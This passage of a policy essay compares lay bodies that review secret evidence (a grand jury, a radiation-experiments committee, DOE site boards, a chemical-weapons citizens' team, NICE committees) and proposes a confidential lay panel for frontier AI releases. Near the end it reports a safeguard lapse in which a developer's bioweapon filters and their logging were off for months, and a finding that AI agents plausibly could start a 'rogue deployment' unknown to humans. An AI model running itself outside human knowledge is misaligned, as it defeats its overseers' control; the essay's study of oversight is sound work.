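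McKinley co-wrote a book about the investigation, *The Ambushed Grand Jury* (2004), and won a seat in the Colorado legislature the same year. Even as an elected official, he could not freely tell voters what he had heard as a juror. They knew he objected to the plea agreement but had to judge his objection without the testimony that would have helped them most.

### The committee on human radiation experiments

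In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published articles by Eileen Welsome naming some of the hospital patients doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s to study how the body handled it. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, was already trying to open her department's records. In January 1994 President Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate what the government had done and whether it had been ethical.

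Thirteen of the committee's fourteen members were experts in fields such as medicine, law, history and bioethics, including the chair, Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University. The fourteenth, Lois Norris, a bank executive from Omaha, was the citizen representative. Clinton told agencies to give the committee all relevant documents, including those still secret. Members and staff with clearances could read classified files.

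Their position was therefore similar to the one Wade later planned for cleared members of the radiation board, but the committee handled it differently. When its staff found an important secret document, they asked the agency to declassify it, so that the committee could quote it and readers could look it up instead of having to trust a summary.

One such document, an April 1947 memo, did much to change the accepted history of the subject. In it, O. G. Haywood, a colonel at the Atomic Energy Commission, instructed officials to classify as secret any documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Once the memo was public, the agencies had little room to dispute that officials had used secrecy to protect themselves from embarrassment. If the committee had merely reported this, the agencies could have disputed its reading of documents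 that nobody else could see.

The committee gave Clinton its final report in October 1995. It had counted almost 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974, many of them small studies with weak radioactive tracers that probably did no physical harm. It recommended that the government apologise to subjects or their families, and compensate them, when officials had concealed information about an experiment to avoid embarrassment or legal liability. The committee published a separate volume on its sources, and its records went to the National Archives.

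Declassification left some questions open. Some collections of records had disappeared, and the committee admitted that the historical record was incomplete. Its work satisfied few of the victims' advocates. Welsome's book *The Plutonium Files* (1999) criticised its conclusions as too lenient. But she and other critics could argue from much of the evidence the committee had used, whereas nobody who disagreed with the Rocky Flats jurors or their prosecutors could do so.

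The committee also recommended that an independent panel review any future classified research on human subjects before it began, and that the panel include citizens with security clearances as well as outside experts. In 1997 Clinton directed agencies to put a cleared member from outside government on the boards that approve such research. Any member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office. These appeals do not inform the public, but they let an outvoted lay member take an objection to a secret project beyond the board.

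### Who decided what the public could hear

None of the three bodies had the final say over what it could publish. The radiation board depended on the Department of Energy to decide what was classified, and the health department told it how the law treated the result. The Rocky Flats jurors depended on a judge. The committee on human experiments had to ask the agencies it was investigating to declassify their own records, so its success depended heavily on a president and an energy secretary who wanted the records open. Less sympathetic agency leaders could have refused many of the requests or delayed them until the committee's time ran out.

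The age of the secrets also mattered. Most of the committee's documents were at least twenty years old, and many concerned medical studies, so releasing them posed little danger. A panel that reviewed a current weapon, or the weaknesses in an AI developer's safeguards, could not expect the same response, but it could still ask whether material could be released. The Department of Energy took only until 14 February to find that the Iowa site profile contained nothing classified. If the board had been able to get that answer a week earlier, it would not have had to vote on the assumption that the document would stay secret.

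The bodies also differed in whether outsiders could see disagreement among their members. The radiation board voted by roll call in meetings open to anyone, so the Iowa workers knew that Gibson and Melius had declined to support the delay. Jay Katz, a member of the committee on human experiments, attached his own statement to its final report, arguing for stronger protection of research subjects. Grand jurors vote in secret, and the public learned how strongly some of the Rocky Flats jurors had disagreed with the prosecutors only because those jurors spoke out, which grand jurors normally do not do.

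A body that cannot publish its evidence can still give the public some means of checking its work. Before Griffon left for Germantown, anyone who listened to the telephone meeting learned that four people would spend a day with the classified records, which period they were studying, and that SC&A feared it would need more time. Listeners could not have judged whether the readers interpreted the records correctly, but they could have noticed if the readers had come back after an hour or if officials had turned them away.

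## Whether seeing secrets gives lay people influence

Lay members can study secret evidence carefully, report honestly on it and still change little, as the Rocky Flats grand jurors found. The case for direct access depends on decision-makers taking account of a panel's conclusions. A panel that knows the secrets may not have more influence than one that doesn't.

Comparing three arrangements gives a rough idea of what access to secrets adds. Lay members of the US Department of Energy's site advisory boards work from public documents. In a late-1990s project to find new ways of destroying chemical weapons, four citizens read companies' confidential bids on behalf of a larger group. In England, lay members of the committees that appraise new medicines read companies' confidential data and help make the decision.

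### The Department of Energy's site boards

By the early 1990s the Department of Energy faced decades of work to clean up the sites where it had made nuclear weapons, and many people living nearby did not trust it. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called for a way to make clean-up decisions that everyone affected could accept. A committee on the clean-up of federal sites recommended local advisory boards in 1993, and the department set them up in 1994, according to the *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996), which EPA and the department issued together. Legally they are one board, with local chapters that meet and give advice separately. The chapters covered eleven sites in 1996. Eight chapters remain, at Hanford, Idaho, Nevada, northern New Mexico, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River.

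Most members are lay people. The Department of Energy tells applicants that they need no experience. Members serve two-year terms, for up to six years, and receive travel expenses but no pay. The department appoints them and tries to balance local viewpoints, so a chapter may include business people, environmental activists, plant workers and local officials.

The board's charter lapses every two years unless the Department of Energy renews it. In March 2026 the department announced in *Renewal of Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* (2026) that it would renew the charter on 7 April. It expected the board to have about 160 members and cost about $2.9 million a year.

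### Whether the site boards see secrets

The boards' rules suggest that they are not a precedent for showing secrets to the public, although people sometimes cite them as one because these sites made plutonium, enriched uranium and other weapons materials. Under the 1996 guidance, the department was to make any document it gave a board available to everyone else. Board and subcommittee meetings are open. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022) allowed a chapter to close a session for security reasons only if the head of the department approved it in writing. Legal residents who are not citizens may serve, so a clearance, which generally requires citizenship, cannot be a condition of membership.

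Some members have probably held clearances through their jobs rather than through the board, because the 1996 guidance suggested including plant employees. They could not have repeated what they knew in a public meeting. There seems to be no published case of the department clearing a member, or showing one a classified record, for the board's own work, though somebody may have received a private briefing. These boards are a precedent for public advice, and the radiation workers' advisory board, whose founding law lets members apply for clearances, is a much better precedent for access to secrets.

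Members of the site boards depend on the department in other ways. A federal employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas, and headquarters may review officials' presentations in advance. The chair and members help plan the year's work, and the 1996 guidance warned officials not to take over the chair's job. Still, members who never hear about a problem because it was left off the agenda are not much better off than members who lack the clearance to read about it.

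### How often the department agrees

The department says it has accepted, at least in part, 84% of the nearly 1,830 recommendations the board has made since 1994. The department fully or partly implemented 90% of the 42 recommendations the board made in the two years before the 2026 renewal.

These figures are weak evidence of influence. The department compiled them to justify renewing the board, and it counts partial acceptance as a success. Members may also have recommended things that officials already intended to do. The figures don't show how many clean-up decisions would have been different without the advice.

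The board is also making fewer recommendations, averaging about 57 a year over some 32 years but only 21 a year recently. Having fewer chapters doesn't fully explain the drop. Even if there had been eleven chapters throughout, each would have averaged about five recommendations a year, while the present eight average fewer than three each. The chapters may be writing broader recommendations, or they may have less to say as the work becomes routine.

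Under the 1996 guidance, the department must tell the board what it did with each recommendation and explain why it rejected any part. Local offices try to reply within 90 days. Members therefore usually learn whether officials disagreed with them and why, but the department remains free to disagree.

The guidance says the department mainly needs a clear account of the community's principles, priorities and values. It gives two citizen groups at Hanford as examples, one on future land use and the other on waste tanks. Both had a major effect on the revised agreement governing the clean-up there. Questions like these are close to those Dahl thought citizens could answer from public information.

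### Fernald

The strongest case of lay influence without access to secrets is Fernald, a plant northwest of Cincinnati that processed uranium for nuclear weapons until 1989. In the 1980s its neighbours learned that the plant had released uranium dust into the air and contaminated wells. In 1993 the Department of Energy convened a citizens' task force, which later became one of the local site boards. John Applegate, a law professor, chaired it, and its members included residents, local officials and plant workers.

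Many neighbours had wanted the department to remove all the contamination. The task force's consultant turned the problem into a board game, in which members placed chips representing amounts of contaminated soil on a map of the site. They could see how quickly the volume of soil grew under stricter clean-up standards. They also had to consider that some other community would receive whatever left Fernald.

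In July 1995 the task force recommended that the department ship the most dangerous waste elsewhere and bury the much larger volume of lightly contaminated soil and debris on the site. It also wanted the aquifer under the plant protected, and it ruled out future homes and farms there. The department and its regulators largely followed this plan. They finished the main clean-up in 2006, and much of the site is now a nature preserve.

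According to the 1996 guidance, the members concentrated on the future use of the site and chose not to review every interim report. This probably made their advice more useful, because future use determined how clean the soil had to be, and therefore how much waste there would be to move.

However, the recommendation also suited the department, since burying most of the waste on site was much cheaper than moving it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the members had insisted on removing everything and the department had agreed. Still, officials would have found it very hard to bury waste beside neighbours who opposed it. The task force could work in public only because the department had already released its measurements of the contamination. Fernald therefore supports the case for publishing information instead of showing it to a panel.

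Rocky Flats also had an advisory board, which met in public. The Department of Energy says the boards there and at Fernald played "a vital part" in winning support for the clean-up. The Rocky Flats grand jurors achieved much less, but they were trying to have people charged, which officials resist far more than advice on a clean-up.

### The search for an alternative to incineration

In the 1980s Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its chemical weapons, roughly 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents. The Army chose to burn them. Some people in Madison County, Kentucky, first learned that some of the weapons were stored nearby when the Army held a public meeting about its plans. One resident asked what would be left after the burning, and the officials could not answer, according to the National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015). People near the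 storage sites formed a coalition against incineration in 1991. At first some of them wanted the Army to ship the weapons elsewhere, but after talking to activists in Utah, a likely destination, they began to press the Army to destroy the weapons on site by a different method.

Opponents of incineration won their main point in 1996, when Congress told the Defense Department to demonstrate at least two alternatives for "assembled" weapons, which contain explosives or propellant as well as a chemical agent. Congress provided $40 million and required a manager from outside the Army's existing disposal programme. It also barred spending on incinerators in Kentucky and at Pueblo, Colorado, until the department had reported the results. Before any citizen joined the new programme, therefore, officials had a strong reason to find something the opponents would accept.

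The Defense Department hired the Keystone Center, a nonprofit that mediates policy disputes, to convene the Dialogue on Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment. The Dialogue had 35 members in 1999, according to the National Academies, though their 2015 report gives 32. Its members included residents, national campaigners, state and tribal representatives, federal regulators and the programme manager. Those from outside the department were unpaid volunteers. Some of the lay members had been studying chemical weapons disposal for years.

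The Dialogue first helped to write three sets of criteria for officials to use in judging proposals. The first set consisted of pass-or-fail tests, such as whether a process was really something other than incineration. The second helped officials choose which processes to demonstrate, based on how well they would work, their safety, their effects on health and the environment, and business matters such as the bidder's past performance. The third was for judging the demonstrations and included a plant's lifetime cost. After three meetings, the members agreed on all of the criteria by consensus in July 1997, and the Defense Department asked for proposals on 28 July. The Dialogue itself wrote that request, according to the *Interim Design Assessment for the Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) by the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, but the 1999 account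 describes a smaller role.

At this point no company had submitted a bid, so nobody in the Dialogue had seen a company's secrets. But the members had already influenced which bids could win.

### The four who saw the bids

Officials had to compare the bids in private because companies would not describe their processes in detail if competitors could read the descriptions. Doug Hindman, a Dialogue participant who later chaired Kentucky's citizens' commission on chemical weapons, told the National Academies that the Dialogue's members worried because they could not know whether officials would apply the agreed criteria or "tweak" them.

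The Dialogue also wanted independent technical advice. The programme manager agreed to pay a consulting firm, SBR Technologies of South Bend, Indiana, to work with four Dialogue members as the Citizens' Advisory Technical Team. The four signed nondisclosure agreements with every company that had proposed a technology, and then had access to all of the companies' proprietary information. They took part in the procurement, evaluation and selection, but had no vote.

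Twelve firms had submitted proposals by September 1997, and in October officials announced that seven had passed the first tests. The citizens' team and the government's technical staff identified what was missing from each of the seven proposals, and separated the gaps that a company had to fill at once from those that could wait for the demonstration. Members of the citizens' team also joined visits to all seven companies. In April 1998 the department ranked the proposals and dropped one, and in July it chose three for testing, from Burns and Roe, General Atomics, and a partnership of Parsons and AlliedSignal.

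Accounts of the team's part in the ranking differ. In 1999 the National Academies wrote that the department had ranked the proposals "with the help of" the team. In a 2015 report they wrote that the citizens did not take part in the ranking but could see that officials used the criteria and weightings as intended. Both accounts may be right if the four discussed the evidence and left the scoring to officials. The difference matters because people who advise might change the result, not just vouch for the procedure. It is unclear whether the four ever changed a ranking.

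### What they could tell the others

When the four returned to the Dialogue, they could not explain exactly what had happened. According to Hindman, they instead presented "their impressions of the legitimacy of the process". They also reported to citizens' groups, according to the National Research Council's *Systems and Technologies for the Treatment of Non-Stockpile Chemical Warfare Materiel* (2002).

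This worked better than might be expected because the other members had a narrow question. They had written the criteria themselves, so they mostly needed to know whether officials had followed them. Someone who had watched the officials work could answer that without revealing any company's chemistry. If the Dialogue had asked the four which company's process was safest, they would have had to give reasons for their answer to be trusted, and many of those reasons would have been confidential.

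The arrangement had weaknesses. Hindman recalled that the government had selected the four, which would mean that officials helped choose the people who vouched for them. The programme under review also paid the consultants. But the other members had worked with the four in the same group for months, so they had some basis for judging whether to believe the four.

Other people also checked parts of the work. A National Research Council committee of experts evaluated all seven proposals that had passed the first tests and published its assessments without the proprietary details. It decided not to rank the proposals or recommend one. One unsuccessful company protested to the General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog, which dismissed the protest in March 1999 after a detailed evaluation. Citizens who doubted the team's report could at least see that neither body had reported a rigged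 contest.

Congress seems to have valued the arrangement. When it ordered an evaluation of three more technologies, it told the programme manager to keep using the Dialogue, the citizens' team and their consultants, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Demonstration Test Results of Alternative Technologies* (2001). The law now required the team, which had begun as a concession to worried citizens.

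### What the Army built, and why people accepted it

For Pueblo, the Army chose to neutralise the mustard agent, breaking it down chemically in liquid, and then let microbes digest what remained. For the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, it planned to neutralise the agent and follow this with very hot, high-pressure water treatment. The Kentucky plant finished destroying more than 523 tons of agent in 2023, according to the *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) by PEO ACWA, the Army office that ran the plant. The main plant neutralised the nerve agent, as planned.

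In 2005 the National Research Council reported that the Dialogue was widely seen as a success because it had produced a consensus on the technology for Pueblo. Colorado issued the plant's first permit quickly, seven months after the Army applied. But the Council said there was also goodwill around Pueblo because residents expected the project to bring a great deal of money to the area. Some residents still distrusted the Army, and some complained that it had told them too little about leaking munitions found in 2003.

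When a National Academies committee held a public meeting in 2015 on what to do with the liquid waste, one member of the public came. The citizens' leaders and the Army's outreach staff told the National Academies that Kentucky residents trusted their representatives in dealings with the Army to protect them. The low attendance might reflect the informed delegation that Dahl hoped for, but it could also mean that people had lost interest.

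Robert Futrell's *Technical Adversarialism and Participatory Collaboration in the U.S. Chemical Weapons Disposal Program* (2003) compares two ways of making decisions in the programme. At first the Army controlled information tightly and consulted people only after it had decided, but later citizens worked alongside officials. The comparison is useful because the weapons were the same, but other things had changed too. Congress had intervened, a new manager had taken over and the Army could no longer simply build incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado.

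*Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament* (2023) offers a different explanation. It compares the chemical weapons programme with the stalled attempt to dispose of American weapons plutonium, which Duke Energy's fuel test at Catawba was meant to support. The technical problems were broadly similar, but the organisation responsible for chemical weapons adapted its plans and those responsible for plutonium did not. On this view, citizens may have influenced the Army partly because its programme was already able to change course. The two explanations are compatible, since public opposition may have pushed the programme to adapt.

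### Lay members who help to decide about medicines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which new medicines to fund, and the health service normally has to pay for those NICE recommends. Independent committees appraise the medicines. Each committee has a few lay members, often people with experience as patients or carers, alongside doctors, health economists and other specialists.

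A company that wants NICE to recommend its drug submits trial results and an economic model, and marks the parts it wants kept confidential. These often include unpublished data and the discount it is offering the health service. Committee members can read this material after promising to keep it confidential, while the public gets papers with those passages blacked out. An academic group independent of the company checks the submission, so lay members do not have to find errors in the model themselves.

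The NICE committee discusses much of the evidence in public. It goes into closed session to discuss confidential figures, and the company's representatives leave before it decides. Members usually decide by consensus, but if they vote, the lay members vote too. NICE publishes its reasons, but it sometimes leaves out the estimate of a drug's value for money, which may have settled the decision, because readers could use it to work out the company's secret discount.

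These lay members have more formal power than anyone in the Dialogue or on a site board had, but their actual influence is harder to measure. A few lay votes would rarely decide the outcome in a much larger committee, and a consensus decision doesn't show who persuaded whom. Patrick Brown, Ferhana Hashem and Michael Calnan observed appraisals for *Trust, Regulatory Processes and NICE Decision-Making* (2016) and found that committees dealt with the uncertainty in companies' models partly by judging how far they could trust the people and systems behind those models. Lay members may be as good at that as specialists. But the research is about committees as a whole, so it cannot show how many decisions would have been different without the lay members.

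NICE also had a Citizens Council, thirty members of the public whom it first convened in 2002 to advise on questions of value. They did not appraise particular drugs, so they did not need companies' confidential data. The council advised that a patient's age should count only when it affects the benefits or risks of a treatment, and NICE adopted that view as one of its principles. In 2006 most of the council wanted NICE to make exceptions for people in immediate danger of death, but NICE declined. The council thus clearly influenced one general policy without seeing any secrets. The influence of the committees' lay members is harder to trace, even though they saw a great deal of confidential data.

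### What could explain the influence

The table lists four things that might give lay people influence: seeing the secrets, helping to set the criteria before anyone makes a choice, having technical help independent of the people under review, and dealing with a decision-maker who has to respond to them.

| Lay members | Secrets they saw | Part in setting criteria | Technical help | Decision-maker's response |
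|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site boards | None through the board | Advise on priorities | Mostly officials' briefings, with some funds for outside help | Must explain refusals |
| Fernald task force | None | Proposed land use and clean-up standards before the final decisions | Its own consultant | Largely followed the plan |
| Chemical weapons Dialogue | None, except for the team of four | Agreed the criteria before companies bid | A consultant paid by the programme | Programme manager was a member, and Congress had blocked incinerators |
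| NICE committee members | Companies' confidential data | Apply methods that NICE has set | An independent academic group | Lay members share in the decision |

None of these cases isolates the effect of seeing secrets. The four citizens on the technical team had access, but they also had an adviser, agreed criteria and the support of Congress. The site boards lacked access, but they also met under an agenda that officials approved. NICE's lay members had access and a vote, so the vote alone could explain any effect they had.

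The timing gives somewhat better evidence that setting criteria early matters. The Dialogue agreed on its criteria before there were any bids to keep secret, and the Fernald members made their recommendations before the department had settled how clean the land should be. In both cases lay people spoke when officials could still change course easily. By contrast, the Army had earlier brought people in Kentucky a finished plan, which they could only oppose.

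The two bodies with the most visible influence had both technical help and early involvement, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Without their consultant, the Fernald members might have asked for a clean-up standard without understanding its consequences, which would have given officials a good excuse to ignore them.

Whether officials must respond to an oversight body's advice probably matters less than what happens if they refuse it. The Kentucky commission's leaders told the National Academies that they had "no authority to do anything" but had some influence because they had a record of making it known when the community found something unacceptable. Their allies had already persuaded Congress to stop the Army's incinerators. The site boards have a clearer right to an explanation, but the department can still refuse their advice after explaining why.

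The Dialogue had more influence than the Core Group, another citizens' group run by the Army, but the two differed in too many ways to attribute this to the Dialogue's confidential team. The Core Group discussed the disposal of chemical weapons outside the main stockpile, such as old munitions that people had dug up. Like the Dialogue, it brought Army staff together with regulators and citizens, and Keystone facilitated it. It met twice a year and, according to the National Research Council, mostly exchanged information, whereas the Dialogue solved problems and helped to make trade-offs. Some people whom the Council interviewed wanted the Army to give citizens more say in the Core Group's programme, and cited the Dialogue as a model.

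A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, would give two panels the same criteria, adviser and right to a reply, but show the secrets to only one of them.

Hindman's account is the best evidence that access mattered, and it suggests that access protected influence the Dialogue already had. The members had won agreement on the criteria, and the four with access could check that officials kept to them in private. Without that check, the other members might have rejected the result even if officials had followed every rule. Hindman called the team "critical", though he had helped build the process and might be expected to think well of it.

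Lay groups may also get access because they already have influence. The Dialogue could ask for a technical team because its members represented people who had already stopped the Army once, and the programme manager needed their agreement. An agency that expects to ignore its lay reviewers has little reason to show them anything secret. If access mostly goes to groups that officials already have to listen to, those groups will tend to be influential whether or not seeing secrets helps them.

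## How a confidential lay panel on a frontier model could work

Suppose an AI developer let fifteen residents of one country review its decision to release a frontier model, and showed them unpublished material. The panel would only advise, but the developer would promise to respond publicly within two weeks. No developer appears to have agreed to anything like this, and the hours and days below are estimates unless a source gives the figure.

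The developer would start by writing down the safety claims behind its decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that professional evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims. Specific claims would also give lay members something definite to check. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. A lay member with no technical training could ask which measures it did worse on, and whether those were the important ones.

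### Which secrets are worth showing

The organiser would decide what to show the members by asking whether the information could change a lay person's judgement and how much harm a leak would do.

| Information | Could it change a lay judgement? | Harm from a leak | Who would read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Yes, often | Mostly commercial, but serious for some transcripts | Members, except for dangerous transcripts |
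| Risk assessments | Yes, often | Mostly commercial | Members |
| Incident accounts | Yes, often | Low once the developer has fixed the cause | Members |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Their number and age, yes; their details, rarely | Severe until fixed | Advisers, who give members the totals |
| Training methods | Occasionally | Large commercial loss | Advisers, if a claim depends on them |
| Model weights | No | Severe and permanent | Nobody on the panel |

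Members could learn a lot from a test result if they also knew what result would have stopped the release, how many times the company ran the test, and which employees doubted it. They would gain little from reading a model's answer to a question about a pathogen. Most of the information hazards that worried Xiyue are in material that lay people could not use.

Redactions might make risk assessments seem more dangerous than they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four main reasons for redacting the company's public risk reports: legal restrictions, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Protecting intellectual property from competitors is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to withhold a passage from fifteen panel members who have signed confidentiality undertakings. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees.

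If each of those 200 employees had the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of leaking used as an illustration earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 18%. Adding fifteen equally careful lay members would raise it by about one percentage point. If each lay member instead had a 1.4% yearly chance of leaking, which a spotless thirty-year record on Norway's oversight committee would not rule out, the total would be about 34%. Until there is better evidence on how well lay members keep secrets, a developer should show them only information whose publication it could withstand.

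Accounts of incidents may be the material that suits lay members best. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors for about eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that might have revealed the problem. Lay members could ask who was supposed to notice, when somebody first suspected a fault, and whether the company then checked its other systems for the same mistake, all without knowing how the filters work.

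### From selection to public statement

Each member would serve for about 77 hours, in sessions of six hours a day. The working days in the lower half of the table are counted from the day the members start reading.

| Step | Each member's time | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2 hours | 8 weeks |
| Undertakings | 3 hours | Half a day |
| Training | 18 hours | 3 days |
| Advisers read the file | None | 5 working days, in the same week as training |
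| Document room | 24 hours | Days 1 to 4 |
| Session with advisers, then writing questions | 6 hours | Day 5 |
| Developer's written answers, then a hearing | 6 hours | Days 6 to 10 |
| Closed deliberation | 12 hours | Days 11 and 12 |
| Drafting the public statement | 6 hours | Day 13 |
| Disputed redactions and publication | None | Days 14 to 20 |

An organiser independent of the developer would run the lottery that selects the panel. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a professional body to judge who holds control at AI companies, and its funding rules would suit a lay panel too. Funders would commit two years of funding before the first judgement, and no funder would see a judgement before publication unless it was the organisation under review.

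At the Swiss assembly's response rate, 3,000 letters would produce about 76 volunteers, and if the secrecy put off half of them, the organiser could still fill fifteen seats and keep some substitutes. With only fifteen members, about one in five panels drawn purely at random would include nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so the organiser would have to balance the draw. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal tie to its staff, and the panel could use the same test. People who own the developer's shares only through a broad pension fund would have to be exempt, or the test would exclude much of the middle class.

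The organiser would write the members' confidentiality undertaking, and a lawyer whom the developer does not pay would explain it to them. Members could still say whether the evidence had convinced them, repeat anything from public sources and report a suspected crime. METR (2025) worked under much tighter terms when it reviewed OpenAI's experiments on the misuse of an open model, because its agreement required OpenAI to approve the published review. The developer would also sign a promise not to cite the panel in its publicity without linking to the panel's full statement.

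Members would spend the first day of training learning from public material how companies train and test models. On the second day they would practise on a published case, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On the third they would agree on which results would worry them before opening the file, much as the citizens in the chemical weapons Dialogue settled their criteria before any company submitted a bid. The organiser would also give members a short test with known answers, partly to find out which explanations they had not understood.

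Anthropic's February 2026 risk report runs to more than 100 pages. At ten pages an hour, a lay reader would need about ten hours for a report of that length, leaving about fourteen of 24 reading hours for internal reviews, test results and incident accounts. Members would read in a guarded room without phones. The organiser would record who had read what and publish the total hours, so that outsiders could tell whether the panel had done the work.

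*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on software that selects arguments for citizens to consider, contends that people exercise judgement only if they can check why they were shown particular material. The panel would therefore get an index of the whole file and the rule the organiser used to pick the core documents. Members could request anything else in the index except the material reserved for advisers. The paper also argues that an AI model may help people express a thought but should not decide which arguments they see, so members could use one to explain a term but not to choose their reading.

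The members would choose three technical advisers from a longer list after reading about each candidate's funding and affiliations. No candidate will look neutral to everyone. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The panel could ask one adviser to argue that the developer's case fails, whatever that adviser believed.

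Three advisers could not check the evidence from scratch in five days. For comparison, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) assigns six people to OpenAI for four months. The advisers would mostly read the confidential findings of embedded evaluators like these and tell panel members where those findings conflicted with the developer's account.

A limit of twenty-five written questions from the panel to the developer seems reasonable, since METR obtained answers to more than two dozen when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. The developer would have four working days to reply. It could refuse a question, but the panel would publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

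At the hearing, members would decide which employees to call. OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. An employee who is not on an approved list can approach Apollo, one of these assessors, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that employees "help you find your blind spots". Lay members would need this help even more because they have more blind spots.

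**Deliberation.** Each member would first write down privately whether the evidence supported each claim, did not support it, or left them unable to tell. Members would then discuss the claims with only a facilitator present, and answer again. The organiser would keep both sets of answers, because a large shift could mean either that members had corrected one another's mistakes or that a few confident people had dominated.

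**The public statement.** *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a panel of five to seven experts review the confidential evidence behind some research papers and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each. A lay panel could write about as much on each claim, with the vote count, the reasons and any dissent. Disputes over redactions would follow a fixed procedure:

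1. The developer gets the draft for two working days. It may correct factual errors and propose cuts, but it may not ask the panel to change a conclusion.
2. For each cut, it fills in a form adapted from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026): who could misuse the passage and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a partial cut would be enough, who may still see the passage, and when to reconsider.
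3. If the panel objects to a cut, a security specialist whom the organiser appointed before the review decides within three working days.
4. The organiser publishes the statement with every gap marked. The panel says whether it disagreed with the cut and whether the missing words matter to its conclusion.

The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a similar independent reviewer and a record of any material disagreement. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already lets Apollo explain how a cut affects its conclusions. The specialist would still be one of Sagar's gatekeepers, but would have no power over the verdict and the vote count, which the organiser would always publish.

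### The timetable against the releases

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Haiku 5.5 followed in October and the next Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

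An organiser who began recruiting on the day Sonnet 5 came out would have taken thirteen weeks and published the panel's statement on 29 September, after two newer releases. If the members had also needed security clearances, which took nine months to a year for NIOSH's staff, they would have started reading in spring 2027 at the earliest.

A standing panel would avoid most of this delay. Members might serve for eighteen months, with a third leaving every six months, and would finish their training and any clearance applications before reviewing anything. Each review would then take five weeks, including a week for the advisers to read the file. That would have fitted into the nine weeks between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, but not into the three weeks before Opus 5.5. One panel also could not cover the whole industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in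 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

The panel could review a developer's regular risk reports instead of every model release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, independently of its release schedule, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. A panel that reviewed only the regular reports would sit two to four times a year. At nine days a sitting, each member would serve 18 to 36 days a year, which most people could manage only with good pay and a legal right to return to their jobs.

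Regular reports would also let the panel ask about unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model test it too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses it internally.

Review after release does not delay the developer. It is an acceptable compromise for a model that runs only on the developer's own systems, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, although it will be reluctant to take away something customers have paid for. A developer cannot take back published weights, so a panel would have to review the decision to publish them beforehand.

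Competitors would not wait during the five-week review. When Anthropic went public in November, Dario Amodei said the company would pace its releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A developer that means this could accept such a review for its few most important releases. Competitors would gain less from the delay if they accepted the same review, but nobody can currently make them.

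### Problems that the precedents did not have

Most earlier lay reviewers had the backing of a court, a parliament or Congress, but this panel would need the developer's consent. A company could refuse, or leave once the questions became awkward. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of METR's review of four developers in early 2026, reports that any company could have withdrawn silently and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. That rule may have helped METR recruit the companies, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to inform the public.

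The organiser could instead announce each review in advance and report any withdrawal. This would embarrass a company that withdrew, but a company could still refuse at the start. Preventing that would take a law, or a large customer that made the review a condition of its contract. Anthropic's existing promise of outside review requires reviewers with significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, so it would not cover a lay panel.

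Experts also disagree about what the evidence means. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Two specialists could accept every test result behind that finding and still disagree about how much to conclude from "plausibly". The panel's advisers could write a joint note on where they agree, where they differ and what evidence would settle the matter. Members could then judge whether the developer had tried to get that evidence. If it does not exist yet, they can honestly report only that they cannot tell.

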